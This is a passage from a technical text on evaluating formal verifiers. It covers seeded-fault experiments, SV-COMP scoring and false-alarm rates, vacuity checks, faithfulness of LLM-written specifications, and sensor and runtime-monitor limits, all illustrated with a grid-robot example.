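In the Dafny study, people or language models had written the specifications beforehand. *Towards Automated Formal Verification of Backend Systems with LLMs* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) measured a system that also has to produce its own specification. The researchers used four server programs written in Scala, which an AI tool had generated and engineers had checked: a login service, a bank, an email service and a taxi app. They then made 11 faulty versions by hand, each with one bug.

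The system works in three stages:

1. A language model translates the code into Lean, the proof language that the MAESTRO system also uses.
2. The model reads the documentation and writes theorems about what each function should do.
3. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, tries to prove the theorems. If it fails after five attempts, each with up to eight corrections, it tries to prove the opposite. Success at that confirms a bug.

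The last step is necessary because failed proofs are common. On the correct versions of the four programs, the system failed to prove 121 of 293 theorems (41%). If a failed proof counted as a detection, all four correct programs would have been flagged as faulty.

Xu and colleagues report that the system detected 8 of the 11 bugs, and attribute all eight to counterexamples. But their breakdown shows that the proof search found only five. In the other three cases, the model flagged a mismatch between the code and the documentation while writing the theorems. Such a warning is useful to a programmer, but it is a language model's judgment and not a proof.

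At least eight of the 11 bugs are checks that are missing or too weak, such as a deposit function that accepts negative amounts. The system flagged six of the eight, four of them by proof. The three bugs it missed altogether have a familiar look:

- A withdrawal goes into the records with the wrong sign, as a positive amount.
- The function that adds someone to an email group does not check whether the person making the request owns the group.
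- The payment function checks that the user is a passenger, but not that the ride is theirs.

For all three bugs, the system proved neither the relevant theorem nor its negation, so a person would still have to find them among the unproved theorems.

Xu and colleagues did not try to prove the opposite theorems for the correct programs, so they report a detection rate but no false alarm rate. A false alarm is unlikely at the proof stage if the translation and the theorem are right, but about 13% of the theorems about database tables were wrong when the model first wrote them. For this experiment, the researchers chose the best of three attempts by hand before passing it to the next stage.

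### Counting false alarms

Without step 6, the best possible verifier is one that rejects everything. It detects every seeded fault and is of no use to anyone.

Something similar happened in the 2026 Competition on Software Verification, an annual contest between automatic verifiers. The organisers ran a tool called Infer without its developers' participation, and it scored −104,028 points on a group of 6,789 C programs that are all correct (SV-COMP, 2026). Each false alarm loses 16 points, so Infer must have wrongly rejected at least 6,500 of the programs. A tool that rejected faulty programs at the same rate would get an almost perfect score in a test on mutants.

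Even a modest rate of false alarms matters if faults are rare. Suppose one program version in 100 is faulty, and a verifier detects 95% of the faulty versions and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 versions, it rejects 95 faulty ones and 495 correct ones. About five in six of its alarms are false, and programmers will soon stop reading them.

The competition includes both correct and faulty programs and uses a scoring system that makes guessing unprofitable. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, give the points:

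| Verdict | Program is correct | Program is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| "correct" | +2 | −32 |
| "faulty" | −16 | +1 |

A tool that reaches no verdict scores zero, as Beyer (2024), in *Software Verification and Witness Validation*, spells out. The largest penalty is for declaring a faulty program correct, which cancels 16 correct proofs. If a tool is right with probability p when it answers "correct", it gains on average only if

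2p − 32(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must be above 16/17, or about 94%. The threshold for answering "faulty" is the same, because both the reward and the penalty are half as large. A tool that is less sure than that does better to say nothing.

In most categories, the tool scores for a right answer only if it also produces a witness that a separate program confirms.

In 2026 the organisers ran 61 verifiers on 36,402 tasks with C programs, allowing 15 minutes of computing time for each. These were the top three overall:

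| Verifier | Score | Tasks solved | False alarms | Faulty programs declared correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | 31,472 | 16,550 | 7 | 3 |
| CPAchecker | 27,979 | 21,632 | 4 | 0 |
| Symbiotic | 25,471 | 16,158 | 2 | 3 |

CPAchecker came second to UAutomizer overall, although it solved about 5,000 more tasks and made fewer mistakes. This happened because the overall score gives each main category equal weight, however many tasks it contains, and UAutomizer did better in some of the smaller categories. For choosing a verifier for one kind of program, the score in the relevant category is therefore more useful than the overall ranking.

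All three tools are very reliable when they reach a verdict, and their main weakness is that they often reach none. UAutomizer was wrong about once in every 4,000 times that it declared a program correct. In the largest category, which tests whether a program can reach a marked error, CPAchecker led with 8,053 of 14,375 tasks solved. It gave two false alarms and no wrong proofs, but it reached no verdict on roughly 6,000 tasks. In a seeded-fault experiment on programs of this difficulty, more mutants could time out than be accepted, and how timeouts are counted would decide the result.

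The penalties change the rankings. On parallel programs, the newcomer iekke solved 2,473 tasks and Dartagnan 2,052. But iekke gave 44 false alarms and declared 22 faulty programs correct. It lost 1,408 points for these errors, before weighting, while Dartagnan lost 80. As a result, iekke finished third, just behind Dartagnan.

The organisers also rank the tools separately for finding bugs and for proving programs correct. Symbiotic leads the ranking for bugs and UAutomizer the ranking for proofs. Goblint is second for proofs and earned all its points from them. On a mutant, the best answer a tool that can only prove programs correct can give is "unknown". Experimenters must decide before the experiment whether this counts as a detection. It is fair to count it if the tool can prove the original program correct within the same time limit, but the programmer gets no counterexample to start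 from.

These results do not give a detection rate for dropped negations, because most of the tasks are separate programs, not copies with one condition changed. They do show that a credible measurement needs a reliable answer key. Participants can challenge the expected verdict of any task, and the organisers exclude any task they have to change after the deadline.

### The same program written differently

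Equivalent mutants make it harder to count a verifier's misses, but they are well suited to counting its false alarms. If a verifier accepts the original program and rejects an equivalent mutant, the rejection must be a false alarm.

In *Robustness Testing of Intermediate Verifiers*, Chen and Furia (2018) built a test on this idea for Boogie, which sits between Dafny and the solver Z3. Their tool takes a verified Boogie program and makes random changes that preserve its meaning, such as reordering the declarations, merging two preconditions into one, or adding the trivial condition "true".

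Chen and Furia begin with a program of five declarations, which can be ordered in 120 ways. Boogie verified exactly half of the 120 versions and rejected the rest, although its documentation states that the order doesn't matter. Chen and Furia found no simple rule for which versions it would verify. Another verifier, Why3, accepted all 120 using the same solver, Z3, so the likely cause is the way Boogie presents the problem to Z3.

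In the main experiment, they started from 135 programs and generated more than 87,000 variants. With the newest version of Boogie they tried, from 2017, 113 of the programs verified in their original form. For 13 of these, at least one of 100 random variants failed. Further trials with one kind of rewriting at a time brought the number of fragile programs to 16. The 13 programs had 350 failing variants between them:

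| Reason for failure | Programs | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| timeout after 20 seconds | 6 | 252 |
| spurious type error | 5 | 10 |
| reported violation | 2 | 88 |

The large programs that Dafny generated were among the most fragile, with failures for 6 of the 24 that verified. The versions of Boogie and Z3 are old, and current ones may behave differently.

One rewriting, which is especially relevant to faults in guards, puts a "not" in front of an "if" condition and swaps the two branches. For the grid robot, the rule "if the square on the right exists and is dry, move right, otherwise try R2" becomes "if the square on the right is missing or flooded, try R2, otherwise move right". The condition is inverted, but the robot behaves as before. This rewriting never caused Boogie to fail. A good verifier should reject an inverted condition when it changes the behaviour and accept it when the rest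 of the code makes up for it. A tool that only searches for suspicious edits, like Dan's program for undoing the known edits in RoboDx, might well reject both.

Fragility can also inflate a detection rate, because a verifier may reject a mutant due to the rewriting around the seeded fault rather than the fault itself. Mutation tools usually read a program and print it again, which may rearrange it slightly. Chen and Furia therefore passed the original programs through their tool without mutating them and confirmed that reprinting did not change Boogie's verdicts. Step 1 of any measurement on mutants should include the same control.

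### How much a score proves

Suppose that a verifier detects all 50 of the faults in a set. Its miss rate is probably low, but it need not be zero. The arithmetic is the same as for test runs, with seeded faults in place of runs. If the verifier detects all of n independent faults, the largest miss rate m that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 50, this gives 5.8%. A good approximation is 3/n, which gives 6%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it for samples larger than 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which advises surgeons who have not yet seen a certain complication.

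| Faults seeded, none missed | Miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One miss among the 50 raises the limit from 6% to about 9%. The same limits apply to false alarms, so a verifier that accepts all 50 correct programs in a test may still reject up to 6% of such programs.

Small studies give imprecise detection rates. In the backend study, 8 detections out of 11 are consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 39% to 94%. For the five bugs that the proof search found, the range is 17% to 77%. The 70% detection rate that Xu and colleagues report for their method is therefore only a rough estimate.

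The calculation assumes that the faults are independent, but mutants of the same program rarely are. On the grid robot, a model checker returns the same counterexample whether R1's negation or R1's check is dropped, so a tool that finds one fault will almost certainly find the other. In the Dafny study, 27 of the 77 informative mutants pointed to the same weak specification. Fifty mutants from five programs may provide little more information than a handful of independent faults, so it is better to take a few mutants from each of many programs.

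Verification with an exhaustive model checker can still miss faults, because a property may be missing, the environment may never produce the dangerous perception, or the translation may change the program. Seeded faults test all of this at once, so the miss rate and other statistics apply to the properties, environment, translation and checker as a whole.

These limits also apply only to faults of the kind in the sample. Suppose that the 50 faults consist of 45 dropped negations and five dropped checks. If the verifier detects all 50, the limit on its miss rate is 6% for this mixture but 45% for dropped checks alone, because the sample has only five of them. The experiment sets no limit for a fault such as Remote Agent's deadlock, which no edit to a single guard can reproduce.

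## What can still go wrong after verification succeeds

A verdict of "correct" means that a model M satisfies a specification φ. Even if the verdict is right, a robot can still drive into water, because φ may be the wrong requirement or M may differ from the real robot. People often make the same small mistakes in φ as in guards, since they write both in much the same notation.

### A missing "not" in the specification

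Suppose a designer means to write □¬in_water and leaves out the ¬. The result, □in_water, requires the robot to be in water at every moment. The robot starts on a dry square, so the formula is false before the first move. The model checker therefore rejects every version of the program, and the designer soon finds the mistake.

A missing "not" in the "if" part of a property is harder to notice. The contract for one step of the grid robot was that a robot on a dry square is still on a dry square afterwards. As a temporal property, with ○ for "at the next step", this is

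□(¬in_water → ○¬in_water)

Without the first ¬ it becomes

□(in_water → ○¬in_water)

which means only that a robot standing in water leaves it on the next step. The correct robot is never in water, so the property holds in all eight worlds and nothing looks wrong. The robot that has lost the check in R1 passes too. It drives into the water on (0,1) or (0,2), but its next move takes it out again, provided the water doesn't disable it. The robot with the dropped negation in R1 fails only in the world where (2,1) is flooded, because it drives in and stops there.

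Dafny would reject `Step` if its contract had the same slip. Without the `!` in the `requires` line, the method could start on a flooded square, and R3 could leave the robot there.

The program and the property can also share a fault. Suppose the emergency rule R0 has lost its "not", and the programmer writes a property for it by copying the guard:

□(alarm ∧ refuge_flooded → ◇at_refuge)

The faulty program satisfies this property because it drives into the refuge whenever the alarm sounds and the refuge is flooded. The correct program would fail it. The best protection is to derive properties from the hazard instead of the code, preferably with someone other than the programmer writing them. Here, the property □¬in_water would expose the fault.

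Experts also write faulty specifications. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues) describes an earlier study that found 16 bugs in three formally verified distributed systems, including two in specifications. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on one of the systems, IronFleet. Its specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so the system still verified after the investigators disabled the code that removes duplicate requests. Goldweber and colleagues themselves found ten specification bugs in six verified systems, one of which was an Amazon encryption library. The library's encryption method would still have verified if it had returned a single zero byte for every message.

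### Properties that hold vacuously

A property holds vacuously if it is true only because the situation it applies to never arises. "Whenever the robot believes there is water ahead, it stops" is true of any robot that never forms that belief. The environment printed for Safe-ROS never generated `too_close`, so a property about what the robot does whenever it believes `too_close` would hold vacuously.

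*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) cites IBM researchers who found that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, notes later studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. But a vacuous pass can also hide a serious bug. In January 2022, Notional Finance found that attackers could have spent the same money twice in its verified smart contract. The proof had gone through despite the bug because part of the specification was vacuous.

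A vacuity check replaces one part of the property with a constant and runs the model checker again. Take the property

□(**B** water_ahead → ◇stopped)

Replacing the "then" part with "false" gives □(**B** water_ahead → false), which is the same as □¬**B** water_ahead. If this holds, the robot never believes water is ahead, and the original property was vacuous. If it fails, the counterexample is a run in which the robot does believe this, so the original property applied at least once.

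Replacing the "if" part with "true" gives □◇stopped. The grid robot satisfies this in every world, because it stops after at most four moves whether or not there is water. Verifying the original property therefore shows nothing about how the robot responds to water. In general, the replacement should be the constant that makes the property hardest to satisfy, which is "false" for a part under an even number of negations and "true" for a part under an odd number. (An "if" part counts as negated, since p → q means ¬p ∨ q.) If the part occurs only once in the property, each check takes one extra run.

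The check also helps with the missing "not" in □(in_water → ○¬in_water). Replacing the "then" part with "false" gives □¬in_water. The correct robot satisfies this formula, so the check reports a vacuous pass. The robot without its check in R1 violates it, so no vacuous pass is reported, but a designer who looks at the counterexample will see the robot standing in water and know that something is wrong.

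Deductive proofs need a different check, because anything can be proved from contradictory assumptions. Silva and colleagues add the line `assert false` at the end of the code and run Dafny again. If Dafny proves it, the assumptions contradict each other and the original proof doesn't show that the code is correct. If Dafny can't prove it, the assumptions are probably consistent, but the solver may have failed to find a contradiction.

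### Strengthening and weakening a specification on purpose

Purandare and Somenzi's *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* describes vacuity detection as a search for properties that hold and would still hold if strengthened. IronSpec strengthens specifications by small edits, such as changing `<=` to `<`, and discards any edit that makes the specification weaker, equivalent or vacuous. If the program still verifies, a person has to decide whether the additional requirement was intended. Preconditions are weakened instead, and if the program still verifies, it works in more situations than the original specification covered.

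Silva and colleagues instead look for a second program that satisfies the same specification but gives a different result for the same input. If one exists, they call the specification weak. One example is a method that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its postcondition requires only that the answer not be negative, so a version that always returns 0 verifies, although the right answer for one ladder is 462. Of 3,910 verified Dafny methods in two benchmarks, 3,323 (85%) had weak specifications. In one group of files, 70% of the specifications labelled strong in the benchmark were weak.

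A specification that is weak in this sense is not always faulty. The contract for `Step` is weak because it allows the robot to try moving down before it tries moving right, which is fine. The second program shows what else the specification allows, but the designers have to decide whether that is acceptable.

### Specifications written by language models

Language models now write many specifications and models. A parser can check their grammar but not whether they mean what the user intended. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) uses the term "silent failures" for formulas that are valid in form but wrong in meaning. In one example, a navigation system in a certain mode must eventually output one of four results. GPT-4o left out the "eventually", so its formula required a result immediately. This error makes the property too strong, so it is more likely to cause a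 false alarm than to hide a bug.

In *PAT-Agent*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models turn English descriptions of 40 systems into models for the model checker PAT. When a single language model did this directly, 42.5% to 75% of the results compiled, depending on the language model, and 37.5% to 52.5% met all the user's requirements. With a second language model planning first, all 40 compiled, but ten still violated at least one requirement. PAT-Agent then fed the counterexamples back for up to five rounds of repair, after which all 40 passed.

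The repair loop can fix faults such as a dropped check. In the paper's main example, PAT found a run in which the owner starts the engine and gets out, and the car drives off. The suggested repair is to make the guard on driving also check that the driver is in the car. This works well for a design that exists only as a description. If the model were supposed to represent existing software, the repair could add a check that the software lacks, and the model would then pass verification while the software still had the fault.

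Verdicts can also be mostly right even when some translations lose part of the meaning. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 translate plans into a formal model and a temporal formula, then used the model checker NuSMV to check whether each plan was valid. 6.87% of the cases ended without a verdict, mostly because of faulty syntax, and 95.9% of the remaining verdicts were right. In some cases, the formal model passed verification without fully reflecting the plan. When asked directly whether the plans were valid, with no formal checking, GPT-5 was right 99.6% of the time. A formal verdict is easier to inspect than a bare answer, but here the translation introduced more errors than the model checker removed.

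The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) cites this study and a larger gap on a benchmark called Planetarium. A planner could read 96.1% of GPT-4o's descriptions of planning problems, but only 24.8% of the descriptions had the right meaning. GPT-4o is an old model, but newer ones have trouble with meaning too.

The hardest case is a specification for code that may be wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave language models 903 faulty C programs, each with its requirement in English, without mentioning that the code was faulty. These are the results for GPT-5.5:

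| Specification | Programs |
|---|---|
| not valid in form | 176 |
| faithful to the requirement, so the faulty code fails | 235 |
| wrong in some other way, but the code fails anyway | 156 |
| copies the fault in the code, so the code passes | 27 |
| too weak to expose the fault, so the code passes | 6 |
| could not be classified | 303 |

About 80% of the specifications were valid in form and 26% were faithful. The true share of faithful specifications is probably higher, because many of the unclassified ones were too complex for the automatic check. Wang and colleagues had also turned off the models' reasoning mode. The most dangerous outcome, faulty code passing, occurred in only 33 of 903 cases. In 27 of those, the model had copied the fault, the same mistake as copying R0's faulty guard into its property.

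However, a good specification can score low because the prover fails to find a proof. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested specifications by having a language model prove that they accept known correct results. Of the specifications written by the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 78% were valid in form and 28% passed every test. But the same prover could show that only 30% of the specifications written by human experts accept the correct results, so much of the apparent shortfall came from failed proofs.

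Two recent proposals aim to detect formulas with the wrong meaning without using a reference answer. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) has the same requirement formalised in two differently structured languages and checks that the results agree. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) generates runs on which alternative formulas disagree. For example, the requirement might be "if the alarm sounds, go to the refuge". In one run, the alarm sounds and the robot moves right once more before going to the refuge. This run violates the requirement if "go" means "go immediately", but not if it means "go eventually". Most people can judge whether a run like this is a violation even if they can't read the formulas.

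### A flood sensor wired backwards

Suppose the grid robot's program and specification are both right, but its flood sensor is wired backwards, so it reports water on dry squares and none on flooded ones. On a dry grid, the robot believes there is water to the right and below, so it never leaves (0,0). If (0,1) or (1,0) is flooded, the robot believes only that square is dry, drives in, and stays there because it believes the dry squares ahead are flooded. It behaves exactly as if the programmer had dropped the "not" from both R1 and R2.

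A model checker would find those two faults immediately in the program, but it can't find them in the sensor. The property □(**A** move_right → ¬**B** flooded_right) still holds because the checker proved it for all possible sensor reports, including those from a backwards sensor. The same is true of every other property of the robot's beliefs and actions that the checker proved this way.

Dennis and colleagues still defend checking beliefs. In their view, no one can guarantee what effects an autonomous system will have in the real world. A detailed model of the world needs many assumptions, buried where users and even the modellers may not notice them. They therefore prefer to verify the agent's choices for any information it might receive, and to state assumptions about sensors and motors separately, as logical formulas. They also consider this the right way to check whether an agent would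 make the same decisions as a human operator, given the same sensor readings.

Writing out the assumptions does help. To prove that the grid robot stays dry, we need

□(flooded_right → **B** flooded_right)

together with the same statement for the square below and the assumption that the motors work. The formula runs in only one direction. False reports of water make the robot overcautious, but only missed water can make it drive in. A test engineer now knows what matters most and can check it by putting the robot next to a puddle, which would expose the reversed wiring at once.

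Stating an assumption doesn't make it true, and a sensor that passes a test today may fail next month. The loss of the Hitomi satellite began with a wrong estimate of its rotation. The comparison with a human operator is also limited, because a person whose instruments reported water everywhere on a dry day would probably suspect the instruments, whereas the grid robot has no rule for doubting its sensor. The division of work that Dennis and colleagues propose is sound as long as someone also checks that the agent's beliefs match the world, and nobody presents a proof about those beliefs as a proof about where the water actually is.

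### Motors, timing and compilers

The motors can also behave differently from the model. Suppose a wheel sometimes slips, so the robot stays where it is when told to move right. Adding this outcome to the model takes one extra branch per move. The safety property still holds because the robot stays on a dry square, but the robot may now slip forever and never reach the target, even on a dry grid. If a slip can send the robot down instead of right, the safety property fails as well. With water on (1,0), the robot can try to move right from the start and slide down into the water. Designers who worry about a particular defect can add it to the model in this way and run the check again.

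Verification can miss timing errors if the model treats actions as instantaneous. If the water rises while the robot is driving, a report that was true when the robot set off is false by the time it arrives. The deadlock in Remote Agent came from a similar gap between checking a condition and acting on it. Finding such faults requires a model that includes the passage of time, like those used for the surgical robot and the vehicle platoon.

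A proof about source code also doesn't cover what the compiler does to that code. CompCert, a C compiler with its own formal proof, is much safer than an ordinary compiler, but Goldweber and colleagues cite a study that found two bugs in it. According to Silva and colleagues, one known fault was that CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor did not limit the width of a constant stored inside an instruction. Of the 16 bugs in the three distributed systems, 14 were outside the specifications, in the verification tools and in the unverified code that connected the systems to the rest of the computer.

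### Several methods on one rover

No single method covers all of these gaps, so *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) combines several to verify a simulation of NASA's Mars rover. The real Curiosity takes most of its instructions from Earth, so the researchers added a GWENDOLEN agent to make the decisions. The agent drives the rover between waypoints, skips any with high radiation, and should keep the arm and mast closed in strong wind.

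| Part of the system | Method | Example of a property |
|---|---|---|
| the agent's decisions | AJPF | if the rover sets out for waypoint A, it eventually believes it is there |
| the link between agent and environment | Dafny | the agent takes no action until the wheels, arm and mast are ready |
| messages to the wheels, arm and mast | FDR4, a model checker for communicating processes | every command eventually gets a result |
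| sensor readings during a run | ROSMonitoring, a tool for runtime monitors | wind speed and radiation are never negative |

The rover also ran in Gazebo, a 3D simulator with a model of the Martian terrain. Cardoso and colleagues report verifying the properties but describe no faults found by any of the methods. The study therefore shows how to divide the verification of a robot among several tools, but not how many faults the combination would catch.

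Some of the properties would let faults through. One Dafny condition requires the method that assesses a waypoint to return "Fine" if wind and radiation are both below 5. On its own, this condition would also accept a method that returned "Fine" when the wind was far above 5, because it doesn't specify when the method must not return "Fine". Planting a fault in the method, such as changing the wind limit from 5 to 50, would have shown the gap. The AJPF property in the table has a familiar limitation, since it concerns the rover's belief about where it is rather than its actual location. Cardoso and colleagues also left linking the separate results to future work, so there is no proof about the rover as a whole.

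### Monitors on the running robot

A runtime monitor is a small program that checks a running system's behavior against a formal specification. ROSMonitoring places monitors between the parts of a robot's software, so that messages have to pass through the monitors. Cardoso and colleagues used one to check the assumptions behind their Dafny model during the simulation. This directly addresses the weakness in the approach of Dennis and colleagues, because an assumption written as a formula can become a monitor. Monitors need little computing power and can stay in place after the robot goes into service.

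A monitor checks only the run in progress, so it cannot warn of a fault in the emergency rule until the alarm sounds. A monitor for □¬in_water reports a violation only once the robot is in water, which is too late to be useful. To prevent harm, it has to check each command before the command reaches the wheels, and be able to block it. However, Li and colleagues mention a study of software agents in which blocking unsafe actions could also keep the agents from finishing their tasks.

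No monitor can detect that a liveness property such as ◇at_target has failed, because however long the robot has stood still, it might still arrive. The designers have to add a deadline, as in "the robot reaches the target within four moves", so that a monitor can detect a violation.

A monitor is also limited by its sensors. The rover's monitor would detect a wind speed with the wrong sign, because wind speeds cannot be negative. A similar check on the grid robot would not detect the backwards flood sensor, because "flooded" and "not flooded" are both valid readings. Detecting that fault would require a second, independent sensor, such as a moisture detector under the robot's front edge, and a monitor that stops the robot when the two readings differ.

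That monitor would have its own guard, which a programmer could get wrong in the same ways, so the monitor needs to be tested with seeded faults as much as the program it checks.
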